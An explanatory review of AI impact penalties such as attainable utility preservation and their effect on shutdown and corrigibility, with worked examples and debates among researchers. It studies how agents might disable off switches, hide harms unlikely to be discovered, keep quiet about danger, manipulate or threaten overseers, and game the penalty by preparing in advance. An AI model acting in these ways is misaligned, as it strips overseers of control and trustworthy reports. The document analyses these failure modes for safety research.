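The third gridworld, Box, resembles Options. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner. The safe route leaves the box where the agent can still move it, but both routes make the starting state unreachable. Unreachability therefore gives both the maximum penalty, and agents using it scored 0 with every baseline, as did the agent with no penalty. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline,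 they did well in all three gridworlds.

The two papers also agree on why gains should count. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test with the inaction baseline, using relative reachability and then attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses and left it alone when the measure counted gains as well. The papers' results differ for the starting-state baseline, which stopped agents from disabling the switch in Krakovna's experiment but not in Turner's. Krakovna and colleagues think it worked in their experiment because disabling the switch was irreversible.

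These results are stronger evidence of bad incentives than of safety in general. The researchers put one hazard in each gridworld. For every penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted. A penalty that still failed did so at all eight strengths, which is strong evidence against it. When a penalty succeeded, the result shows only that some strength works, and a designer without such a measure would need another way to find it.

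### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later derived a similar method from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task from the state it is in now:

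extra reward = β × D × average of γᴺ over possible future tasks

N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a given future task, and β is the weight given to future tasks. In the experiments, every state of the gridworld was equally likely to be the goal of the next task. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being the last.

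On its own, this reward encourages interference. If the customer eats the sushi, every future task that involves it becomes impossible, so the agent can earn more by taking the dish away. The paper uses this case to define interference formally. There is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, any policy does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

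To remove the incentive, the method filters out tasks that would have been unachievable by default. It adds a hypothetical second agent that has done nothing since the beginning, and counts a future task as complete only when both agents have reached its goal. The formula replaces the exponent N in γᴺ with the larger of the two agents' step counts.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task would take the real agent three steps and the idle one five. The task now contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the real agent gains nothing by being quicker than the idle one. If the task needs the sushi, the idle agent can never complete it, because the customer has eaten the sushi. The task then contributes 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to touch the sushi.

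Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, this filter removes every incentive to interfere. In such environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so its main contribution is to justify that penalty.

Random events make the penalty harder to calculate. For example, someone might walk into the agent's room and knock over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let the vase break in those cases and avoid breaking it in the rest. To tell the cases apart, the idle agent must be exposed to the same random events as the real one. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but the paper gives no method for doing it elsewhere.

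The experiments compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They used Sushi, Box, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects elsewhere:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
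|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, filtered, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the Sokoban puzzles, a coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent cannot return to the starting state after finishing the task. An agent rewarded for being able to return loses that reward however it treats the boxes, so it has no reason to be careful with them. The future-tasks agent loses reward only for the tasks it makes impossible, so it goes around the boxes to keep them movable for tasks that need them.

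The exact calculation ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins. A neural network that estimated the values could handle the puzzle, but about a third of the side effects remained. Both results are for small grids, so the amount of computation needed to work out what an agent could do remains a serious obstacle to using these methods on anything larger.

### How large to make the penalty

For the future-tasks agents, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β at which the agent still completed its task. This is more realistic than consulting a hidden score, because a designer can see whether the agent has finished. For AUP, Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

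Dividing the penalty by the scale gives the designer a rough starting point for choosing λ. When the agent reaches the goal in these gridworlds, the episode ends and every auxiliary goal becomes worth 0, so the penalty before division equals the scale. The agent's reward for finishing is then 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1 it never finishes. In Options, the agent began to push the crate into the corner when λ was small, but the designer of a new environment has no comparable way to know the lower end of the useful range in advance.

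Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against this way of tuning. A designer might lower the penalty through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, only for the next setting to skip the useful range and let it do something dangerous. There may also be no useful range. If the news that the AI had acted would affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems, any action would have a large impact.

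Lindner and colleagues add that chaotic environments make the problem worse. When small disturbances grow, a robot that crosses a room may eventually change the weather, so every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A large λ then stops the agent from moving, while a small one lets it move but may also let it do real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish an altered breeze from a hurricane. An agent that predicts such consequences better will include more of them in the penalty.

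Coarse variables like those of Armstrong and Levinstein only partly help, because the weather is itself a coarse variable and a capable system might replace its designers' variables with finer ones. Lindner and colleagues prefer Armstrong and Levinstein's other idea, which is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. If the weather would have been unpredictable anyway, a robot's footsteps barely change the probability of a storm. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

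## How an impact penalty makes an agent mind its overseer's approval

An impact penalty can make an agent respond to its overseer's wishes even if nobody has told the agent what they are. Turner made this argument in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced AUP. An agent cannot achieve anything after its overseer switches it off, so its attainable utility falls to zero for every goal. An action that makes shutdown more or less likely therefore changes the agent's prospects for all its auxiliary goals, and the penalty counts each change even if the action damages nothing. Turner called the resulting pressure an approval incentive.

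This incentive depends on inaction rollouts, because people can notice what the agent has done and respond while it waits. Turner told Filan in his AXRP (2021) interview that this had been a big part of his thinking. He hoped the penalty would include people's reactions when they disliked what the agent did.

### The impact unit and the budget

The 2018 version of AUP uses as auxiliary goals every goal that a computer program could score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to goals that need shorter programs. No real machine could calculate this, so the essay's theorems describe an ideal agent. The penalty for an action is the weighted sum of the changes in attainable utility across these goals. The agent calculates this sum twice, once for the moment after the action and once for the end of its plan, assuming it does nothing in between, and uses the larger value. Only the later calculation allows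 time for the overseer to react.

To give the penalty a meaningful size, Turner compares it with a standard small effect. He imagines a device that makes one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal, and he calls the immediate penalty for sending that signal the impact unit. The designer then chooses a budget, N:

scaled penalty = penalty / (N × impact unit)

The agent subtracts the scaled penalty from its task score, which lies between 0 and 1. If an action's scaled penalty is above 1, the total is negative even when the agent completes the task perfectly. Doing nothing has no penalty and cannot score below 0, so the agent never chooses such an action. The agent also counts the penalties it has already incurred when considering further actions, so N limits its total impact over a long period, called an epoch, which might last a century.

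Suppose the weighted sum of an agent's attainable utilities is 0.8 while it is running. The impact unit is 0.004 and N is 5, so the agent divides every penalty by 5 × 0.004 = 0.02. If it does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that its overseer will switch it off. An action that raises this chance to 13 per cent and has no other effect lowers the expected attainable utility by 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. The scaled penalty is 0.024 / 0.02 = 1.2, which rules the action out. Raising the chance to only 10.2 per cent gives a penalty of 0.08, which a large enough gain on the task would outweigh. The penalty is 0.4 for each percentage point, so the agent will never take an action that changes the chance by more than 2.5 points.

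### Pleasing and annoying the overseer

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If the agent does such good work that the chance of shutdown falls from 10 to 7 per cent, it incurs the same penalty of 1.2 as if it had annoyed its overseer and raised the chance to 13 per cent. The approval incentive therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the overseer's intentions unchanged, and it can discourage the agent from winning her approval.

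A designer could avoid this by counting changes in one direction only, but each choice creates a problem:

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Both directions | Losses only | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annoys the overseer slightly | 10.2% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Annoys the overseer | 13% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Pleases the overseer | 7% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
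| Disables its off switch | 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 100% | 36 | 36 | 0 |

If the penalty counts only losses, the agent avoids annoying its overseer but can still please her freely. However, the penalty then doesn't cover lying to her, just as it doesn't cover disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues give another example, a factory robot that hides from the people who want to correct it.

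If the penalty counts only gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals, the agent leaves its off switch alone, but the penalty gives it no reason to avoid annoying the overseer. It would want to avoid being switched off only because it would lose its task reward. The penalty would also stop discouraging ordinary destruction, such as breaking a vase, since that makes goals harder to achieve.

Counting both directions matches a standard list of requirements for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises the list, such an agent must not prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button or cause anyone to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the second requirement, because it may be acceptable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

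AUP can discourage an agent from reporting danger. Suppose the agent discovers that a machine it set up earlier is about to injure someone, and that reporting this would raise the chance of shutdown from 10 to 60 per cent. The agent would incur a penalty of 20 for reporting the danger and none for staying silent. Penalising only gains in what the agent can achieve, and not losses, would let it report the danger but would also remove its reason to avoid disapproval.

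### What the off-switch theorems guarantee

Turner proves two results about an agent's off switch. The first covers an agent that, without the penalty, would rather do nothing than disable its switch or switch itself off. The penalty cannot change this preference, because it never makes inaction worse or the other two options better.

The second result covers an agent whose best option without the penalty would be to avoid shutdown. This agent accepts shutdown if the scaled penalty for avoiding it is larger than the extra score it would get by staying on. Because that extra score cannot exceed 1, a scaled penalty above 1 is always enough.

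In the running example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 40 times the probability that the overseer would have used it. If avoiding that shutdown is the agent's only benefit, its expected gain is at most the probability itself. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone however likely the shutdown is. It could gain from disabling the switch only if N were above 200, because N impact units would then exceed 0.8, the value of everything it stands to lose.

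In Turner's example, an agent is on a row of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for standing on each. N is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5. If a person is 95 per cent likely to switch the agent off, disabling the switch changes each attainable utility by 0.95, which gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. The penalty for switching itself off is only 0.1, since the person would probably have switched it off anyway.

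He then supposes that the agent thinks shutdown only 0.1 per cent likely, until it sees the person bring out the switch. The agent now compares its options with a future in which it waits and the person switches it off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is again prohibitive. An agent that kept comparing its options with its original forecast, in which it almost certainly stayed on, would not have this reason to let the person switch it off.

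Neither theorem involves an overseer, and the second covers anything that might disable the agent. An agent whose battery is about to fail for good would incur as large a penalty for replacing it as for disabling its off switch. A commenter on Turner's essay made a similar point about a shutdown button in a gridworld, which could be a supervisor's signal or an obstacle. The agent should respect the signal and remove the obstacle, but the penalty gives it no way to tell them apart. Turner conceded on AXRP that his baseline does not distinguish people's reactions from, say, wind that blows in after the agent opens a door.

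The off-switch game, an earlier model of shutdown, avoids this problem because its agent tries to maximise a person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* explains that such an agent accepts shutdown if it is unsure what that utility is. Designing an agent with that aim is an unsolved problem. AUP's guarantee applies whatever the agent's task, provided that the agent predicts shutdown correctly and maximises its penalised score.

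### Switching the agent off only after bad behaviour

Turner proposes that overseers strengthen the approval incentive by committing to leave the agent running until the epoch ends, unless they observe bad behaviour or the agent reports that its impact unit has stopped working. Under the formula, this would help because good work cannot lower a default shutdown chance of zero and so incurs no penalty, while an action that raises the chance to 3 per cent still incurs a penalty of 1.2.

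The incentive is weakest when the agent expects to be shut down anyway. If the default chance of shutdown is 99 per cent, even appalling behaviour can raise it by only one percentage point, which adds a penalty of 0.4. If shutdown is certain whatever the agent does, neither its actions nor the paperclip device has any measurable long-term impact. Turner added a failsafe for this case, a penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing.

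However, the commitment may leave the off switch less protected. When the default chance of shutdown is zero, disabling the switch does not change that chance, so the approval incentive does not deter the agent from disabling it. If the overseer has no other way to stop the agent, the agent's later misbehaviour will not change the chance either. If the overseer had a second way to stop the agent and used it whenever the first switch failed, disabling the first switch would raise the chance of shutdown, which would give the agent a reason not to disable it.

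Turner also admits that the agent may still do small harms if it is practically certain that nobody will find out. Suppose a harmful shortcut adds 0.1 to the task score and has no other penalised effects, and the overseer would certainly switch the agent off if she discovered it. If the default chance of being switched off is zero, each percentage point of risk adds 0.4 to the penalty, so the agent gains from the shortcut when the chance of discovery is below 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. The penalty would deter careless misconduct, but it would also lead the agent to prefer hidden harms to visible ones.

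The timing of concealment also matters. If the agent destroys evidence after the harm, it makes shutdown less likely than it would be by default, and the penalty counts that as a gain. But if it closes the blinds beforehand, when there is nothing to see, the chance of shutdown may not change. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists concealment and advance preparation among the ways to game the penalty, and proposes intent verification, a further check on whether each action helps with the task.

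In a discussion of what impact measures should achieve, a commenter asked Turner whether an agent might get its way by threatening to cause extreme suffering. He answered that it could hardly hide this from the people it threatened, who would switch it off. The commenter suggested that the agent might threaten other people and force them to keep quiet, or force its overseers to leave it running. Turner said only that the first possibility depended on what the agent wanted. He thought a threat against the overseers would not be credible, because AUP evaluates each action as though the agent then did nothing, which gives the overseers a chance to respond. This argument requires the overseers in the agent's forecast to know that the agent will not carry out the threat, which real overseers might not believe.

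### Giving the overseer time to react

Without a rollout, most of the approval incentive disappears because the agent assumes, as it did in the off-switch test, that it can still prevent shutdown on its next step.

Suppose the agent annoys its overseer, which raises the chance that she shuts it down from 10 to 13 per cent if it then waits. If the agent could disable its off-switch on the next step, its attainable utility just after the action would be close to 0.8 whether or not it had annoyed her. The one-step penalty would therefore be close to zero, compared with 1.2 when the agent waits for her to act. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the version without rollouts avoided disabling the switch only when λ was above 1, which is too high for ordinary tasks.

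The rollout must last long enough for disapproval to have consequences. If an overseer read the agent's logs once a month, the rollout would have to cover at least a month, and the agent would have to predict what she would notice and do.

In the 2018 design, the rollout can last no longer than the rest of the epoch. The penalty therefore captures less of an action's long-term impact as the epoch nears its end, so an agent might postpone its most disruptive actions until then. Turner suggested that overseers could commit to switching off any agent that did nothing for a long time and then resumed acting, but he was unsure how much to trust this remedy.

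He also considered changing what the agent does during the rollout. In a version from 2018 that he described on AXRP, the imagined agent presses a button that asks its engineers to inspect the plan, then does nothing for a month or two. If they dislike the plan, they switch the agent off, which reduces its attainable utility and so gives the plan a large penalty. The real agent would not need to wait for an inspection, because it would predict the result. This resembles Christiano's agent Arthur, who predicts what his overseer would think of an action after long reflection.

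Such a rollout could expose harms that nobody would discover in practice, because the agent would have to assume that engineers always come to look. It would be less useful if the engineers could not understand the plan. Turner told Filan that he had not thought about these schemes for some time because he had become more pessimistic about using AUP for very capable agents.

### Approval noise

Most actions in the real world probably affect an agent's chance of shutdown a little, if only by accident. The impact unit measures only the immediate effect of making a paperclip, so it does not grow to include these small long-term shifts, and the agent will be sensitive to them. Turner saw this as an advantage, speculating that the agent would become much less likely to do things people might disapprove of. He called this "a limited degree of value awareness", but he also listed the noise in the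 long-term penalty among the essay's open problems.

Shah thought the noise might leave the agent unable to do anything useful. He imagined a case where people accept the action that defines the impact unit, but every other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. The penalty might then rule out all the other actions.

Such noise could quickly use up the budget. In the running example, an action that changes the chance of shutdown by 0.2 percentage points adds 0.08 to the penalty, so 13 such actions add 1.04, which is more than the whole task can be worth. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, because the penalty adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. Dividing the same work into smaller actions can raise the total penalty but never lower it.

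To keep the total penalty for 1,000 such actions below what the task is worth, a designer would have to raise N above 400, and at that level the agent would no longer reliably accept shutdown. If it were certain that its overseer would switch it off, the penalty for disabling the switch would be only 0.5, so a task worth more than that could justify disabling it. These figures depend on the assumed size of the noise, but they show how a budget large enough for useful work could also be large enough for the agent to resist correction. Turner later said on AXRP that even if designers could reliably set how much impact an agent may have, he expected competition between companies to push that setting too far.

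Turner replied to Shah that the noise might be useful. The more people approve of an action, the closer its average effect on the chance of shutdown would be to zero, so the agent would tend to choose actions they like. He conceded that the noise might instead be too restrictive and that he did not know. His reply seems to assume that approval doesn't change the chance of shutdown. If approval lowers that chance, the two-sided penalty discourages popular actions too.

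To stop the agent from inflating the impact unit, Turner had imposed a penalty of 1.01 on any action that the agent expected to raise it. Shah also objected that about half of all actions might raise the unit by a tiny amount, which Turner agreed was a good point. Turner later wrote that he had tentatively found another way to calculate the long-term penalty, which would remove the approval noise and the extra penalty for smaller actions. The formula he published with colleagues in 2019 has no paperclip device and no fixed budget.

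### Whether approval makes the penalty depend on values

Shah's broader claim was that an impact measure can hardly have all three of these properties:

- **Objectivity:** it does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- **Usefulness:** it leaves the agent able to do useful things.

A penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing would be objective and safe, but the agent would never act. Shah thought researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and given too little attention to usefulness.

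Turner answered that AUP was neutral about values by design but became somewhat sensitive to them through approval. Shah welcomed this but thought it would capture only part of what people want. For example, the agent could not stop an asteroid that was about to destroy humanity, even if it knew that people wanted it to. This is because the agent would expect the asteroid to destroy it too, so saving everyone would greatly increase its own attainable utilities.

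Shah also argued that the more AUP relies on approval to make the agent useful, the less neutral it is about values. Turner himself had warned against basing an impact measure on learned values, since researchers want impact measures partly as a safeguard in case value learning fails. He replied that AUP does not require learned values as an input.

That is true of the formula, but the penalty still depends on the agent's predictions of how its overseer will react. Predicting whether she will press a button is a narrower task than learning everything she values, and the prediction can be checked against what she does. But the agent responds only to wishes that she would enforce by switching it off, or by changing her mind about doing so. The approval incentive gives it no reason to avoid harms she would tolerate or never notice.

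Shah's test case was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP would either prevent the agent from producing a design or be lenient enough to permit a catastrophe in pursuit of some other goal. One reason was that people might use such a design to build dangerous AI. He added that he would not make this claim if he expected approval and intent verification to have strong effects, but he would then regard AUP as a form of value learning.

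Turner advised caution about claims that no impact measure could work, because AUP had already overcome problems that had seemed unsolvable. Shah agreed that he had stated his claim too strongly, but still thought that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain how it avoids the conflict. In March 2019 he again predicted a strong tradeoff, though neither he nor Turner had a proof.

### Separating the switch from the overseer's opinion

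An agent can manipulate the person who controls its off switch without touching the switch. If it talks its overseer out of a planned shutdown, the two-sided penalty counts this as a gain, just as if the agent had disabled the switch. But suppose an action would raise the chance of shutdown from 10 to 13 per cent, and a reassuring explanation would bring it back to 10. If the agent acts and explains in the same step, the approval part of the penalty is zero, whether or not the explanation is true.

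Turner said on AXRP that AUP does little against manipulation, except by discouraging an agent from using it to seek power. He thought that some versions would help a lot to keep an agent's off switch usable, but that nobody should call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates the requirements that AUP combines. The agent's score has five terms: waiting for the human's decision, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing the task. The terms are weighted so that the task can never justify breaking a safety requirement. The low-impact term is a version of AUP for agents that cannot observe everything around them.

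The switch term penalises any change in the estimated probability that the switch works. It does not measure how likely the overseer is to use the switch, so it does not penalise the agent for winning her confidence. The truthfulness term would penalise a false explanation, even one that left the chance of shutdown unchanged.

Nayebi first analyses a one-round game. The agent can disable the switch and act, wait for a human to allow the action or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. Waiting scores 1 on the first term, and the other choices score −1. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, every optimal agent waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The result that the agent waits follows almost directly from the weights, because no other gain could make up for failing to wait.

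A further theorem covers longer tasks, including those in which the agent creates other agents. It allows for errors in learning each term and gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, which depends on the size of those errors. Nayebi acknowledges that developers still have to find a way to learn the terms accurately. Nayebi also shows that an agent can meet the requirements for accepting correction and still do more harm than good. The proof that this design benefits people on average requires assuming that the overseer always switches the agent off when the available information suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown.

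## When playing to win sets off the penalty

In 2018, Shah used the game of Go to test whether an impact penalty can work without any knowledge of human values. He asked Turner to imagine a world in which people cared so much about being better than machines at games that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol would have been a catastrophe. A penalty that ignores values would be the same in that world and ours, so it would either have allowed the catastrophe there or forbidden a harmless Go program here.

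Turner first replied that a win at Go has hardly any objective impact. Shah said this was his point, because the penalty would then have let the catastrophe happen. He suspected that people in the imagined world would have readily argued that beating them was clearly high-impact. Turner doubted that anyone could falsify a criticism of this kind.

He later argued more fully that a low-impact agent could beat people at games and still leave them able to beat it, for example by shutting it off. Switching off a program is not quite the same as beating it, but his argument depends only on people being able to recover from the loss. Losing at Go, unlike a catastrophe, does not destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. The loss would be irreversible only for someone whose goal was never to lose even once, and Turner didn't think people have goals like that. Shah agreed that his example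 was a bit extreme.

Shah then asked whether a low-impact agent would be free to break a vase, since people can recover by buying another, just as they can recover from a defeat at Go. Turner answered that impact depends on the environment and on the agent's position in it. In a gridworld with no shops, a broken vase can't be replaced, so the penalty is large. Where the agent could replace the vase, the penalty is smaller but still gives the agent a reason to walk round it, since the task doesn't require breaking it.

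In Go, the penalty for winning depends on how the agent models its world. If the agent models itself as a program running on a computer in the real world, winning leaves it able to do nearly everything it could do before. Turner expected such an agent to incur little penalty, apart from any due to approval effects it predicted. If the agent's whole world is the board, a winning move changes much of what it can still do. Its designer would probably have to keep allowing it more impact until it played well enough.

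The exception for approval effects could be large. Suppose a program's owners will retire it if it loses. If it does nothing, it passes every turn and loses, so a winning move saves it from being switched off. A penalty that counts gains as well as losses would then be severe, even though the owners want the program to win. In Shah's imagined world, horrified spectators might switch the program off when they saw it winning, so winning could incur a penalty there too. This partly answers Shah, but only if the spectators would act in time and the program could foresee it.

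### An agent whose whole world is the board

Consider an agent that knows only the board and has one auxiliary goal, such as forming a certain pattern of stones. If it passes, the attainable utility of that goal is 0.6. If it plays the winning move, which uses up some of the space the pattern needs, the attainable utility falls to 0.2. Under the AUP formula from the gridworld experiments, the winning move costs

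λ × |0.2 − 0.6| / 0.6 ≈ 0.67λ

The penalty therefore reduces the value of a win from 1 to 1 − 0.67λ, while passing is worth 0, so the agent plays the winning move as long as λ is below 1.5. At Turner and colleagues' default of λ = 0.67, the win is worth about 0.55.

As λ increases, the penalty changes how the agent wins before it stops the agent from playing to win. Suppose another winning move lowers the auxiliary goal only to 0.5, for a penalty of about 0.17λ. The agent prefers this move at any λ above zero. If the move wins only 80 per cent of the time, the agent still prefers it once λ is above 0.4, giving up some chance of winning to disturb the board less. This fits Turner's remark in the same discussion that nobody had yet shown him a goal that AUP rules out altogether. In the cases people had raised, it ruled out particular ways of reaching the goal.

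A real game also has many moves before the last one, and the agent can incur a penalty for each. If 40 earlier moves each change the auxiliary goal by 2 per cent of its value, they add 0.8λ to the total penalty for winning. If we ignore discounting, the agent now plays to win only if λ is below about 0.68. A value of λ that lets the agent play to win in a short game can therefore stop it from doing so in a long one, even if each move has only a small effect.

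None of these figures reflects harm to anyone. The pattern of stones was arbitrary, and the agent incurs the penalty because it can affect only the board and must change it to win.

### When winning ends the game

Many games end when somebody wins, which raises the penalty for the winning move further. As in the gridworlds, the penalty is then the full λ, because the agent can achieve nothing more. In the board example, the agent will then make the winning move only if λ is at most 1, rather than 1.5.

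The penalty for finishing makes the results of Correction harder to interpret. In this off-switch test, which Turner and colleagues designed, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch.

With inaction rollouts, disabling the switch and reaching the goal each incur a penalty of about λ. The whole plan is worth roughly 1 − 2λ, or −0.34 at the default setting, so the agent does better by letting the switch take effect. If the level continued after the agent reached the goal, only the first penalty would apply, the plan would be worth about 0.33, and the agent would carry it out.

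Without rollouts, disabling the switch adds almost nothing to the penalty, so nearly all of it comes from finishing the level. This version therefore leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, and it does so to avoid the penalty for finishing. At that setting, it would not finish any level that ends at a goal square.

### Penalising an agent for getting better at its own task

In 2020, Turner revised the formula for agents far more capable than the people who design them. He worried that such an agent could become much better at its own task without changing its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. For example, it might build a machine that watches the agent and restrains it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. The agent could then gain any amount of power without being penalised for it.

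He made four changes, whose effects are easiest to see in a game where the agent collects points. In the table below, "future" is the number of points the agent could still collect after the move if it played as well as possible, ignoring discounting. The last four columns give the penalty as a multiple of λ, with each column adding one change to those before it.

| Move | Points now | Future | Own reward | Ignore points now | Rescale | Gains only |
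|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a point | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strengthen the position | 0 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Give up ground for two points | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |

Turner replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward. He reasoned that an agent usually gains power in order to do its task better, so penalising it for getting better at the task removes the motive. The agent also cannot keep this measure low while its real prospects rise sharply, because the penalised return it can attain is never higher than the unpenalised return. But the agent now incurs a penalty of 0.2λ for scoring a point, even though doing so leaves it no stronger than before.

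One option is to ignore points gained immediately, so that the penalty compares only what the agent could achieve from the next step onwards. The agent is then not penalised for taking a point. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab whatever reward is immediately available.

A very capable agent may expect close to the maximum score whatever it does, so even a large gain in power barely changes its expected score. Suppose it expects 0.990 if it waits and 0.991 if it acts. Dividing the change by the expected score after waiting gives a penalty of about 0.001λ. Turner rescaled the penalty by dividing the change by how much the agent loses by waiting, which is also 0.001, so the penalty becomes λ. If waiting is already the best option, this divisor is zero, and the agent waits.

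The agent no longer has auxiliary goals to protect, and a cautious plan often means passing up chances to do better at the task. Turner did not want to penalise that, so he dropped the penalty for losses and kept only the one for gains. The agent can now give up ground for two points without being penalised.

The revised formula is

penalty = λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V − Q(∅))

F(a) and F(∅) are the returns the agent could attain after taking action a and after doing nothing. V is the best return it could attain now, and Q(∅) is the return if it does nothing for one step and then plays as well as possible. Turner thought a randomly chosen action would work as well as doing nothing, unless it systematically helped the agent. That would be useful in a game such as chess, where players can't pass.

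This reverses the earlier result for an agent that is playing to win. The winning move now carries no penalty, because the agent has nothing left to gain afterwards, but the moves that prepare the win are penalised. Turner noted this pattern when he tried the formula on Correction. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 for the original formula without rollouts.

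Counting steps can explain the threshold of 0.125. When the agent walks straight towards a goal, each step brings the reward one step closer than waiting would. The top and bottom of the fraction both equal the value lost by a one-step delay, so the penalty for each step before the last is about λ. Eight such steps add up to a penalty of about 8λ, which equals the reward of 1 when λ is 0.125. The penalty for disabling the switch is about the same as for any other useful step. By this reasoning, an agent with λ above 0.125 would also refuse to walk an equally long route without an off switch, so the result is weak evidence that the formula protects off switches in particular.

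The problem is worse in long games. If a win takes 100 preparatory moves and each incurs a penalty of λ, the agent plays to win only when λ is below 0.01. One forum reader asked how an agent with this penalty could ever be superhuman if it could earn a reward only through actions that produced benefits several steps later. Turner left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

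Krakovna thought that penalising an agent for being able to do its task would make it either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. The count of steps in Correction supports her, at least for that level. She also objected that the revised penalty cannot prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. In her example, an AI system designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The system incurs no penalty for the resulting pandemic if the pandemic makes it no better at designing viruses, but it would incur one for reading biology textbooks.

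Turner accepted that the formula was wrong for everyday side effects. He had designed it for very capable systems, which he expected to do most of their damage by gaining power, and he still thought the idea behind it was workable. In his example, a factory owner tells a manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity, and the manager can still plan ahead. Shah replied that this instruction makes sense only because it names something specific. He didn't know whether it would allow the manager to repair a broken machine, demand longer hours or find better steel. He also had no idea what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them.

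### Lowering the penalty until the agent is useful

The designer has to choose λ whichever formula they use. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that a designer who gradually relaxed a strict penalty might skip the useful range. In 2020, Turner worked out a condition under which this will not happen.

Suppose that every plan has a task score between 0 and 1, and that the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

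score − λ × impact

Call a plan reasonable if it does the job well enough and harms nobody seriously. Let the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, let the best of them score 0.3 more than the worst, and let every catastrophic plan have an impact of at least 10. Two calculations then show how far λ can fall:

- The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any plan too feeble to count as reasonable, and its extra impact is at most 1. It therefore beats all the feeble plans once λ is below 0.3.
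- A catastrophic plan can score at most 1 more than doing nothing, and its extra impact is at least 10. It therefore remains worse than doing nothing until λ is below 0.1.

The designer has a threefold safety margin. Halving λ at each attempt cannot skip the range between 0.3 and 0.1, but dividing it by ten might take it from 0.5 to 0.05, where the first thing the agent does is catastrophic. In general, the margin is the ratio of the smallest catastrophic impact to the largest reasonable one, multiplied by the spread in score among the reasonable plans. Here that is 10 × 0.3 = 3.

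The designer also needs a safe starting value, because the margin is only a ratio and does not show whether a given λ is already too lenient. Turner again suggested using the impact of making one paperclip as the unit and allowing the agent about one unit at first.

A commenter worried that a plan with an enormous impact could have an even larger score, which would outweigh the penalty at any fixed λ, and suggested a hard limit on impact instead. Turner replied that scores in his model cannot exceed 1. The assumption that catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of useful work is harder to defend. Turner conceded that any estimate of this ratio would be informal, but he thought it was at least the right thing to estimate.

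Turner's theorem that a penalty can be tuned safely applies only if the penalty already assigns far more impact to the outcomes people dread than to the ones they want. This condition fails in Shah's imagined world, where the agent models itself as a program on a computer and winning at Go has less measured impact than almost any useful job. A designer who relaxed the penalty far enough to get useful work would therefore have allowed the catastrophic win long before.

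### SafeLife

Most of these arguments concern agents that find the best plan for every λ, and the gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Small disturbances can spread a long way under these rules.

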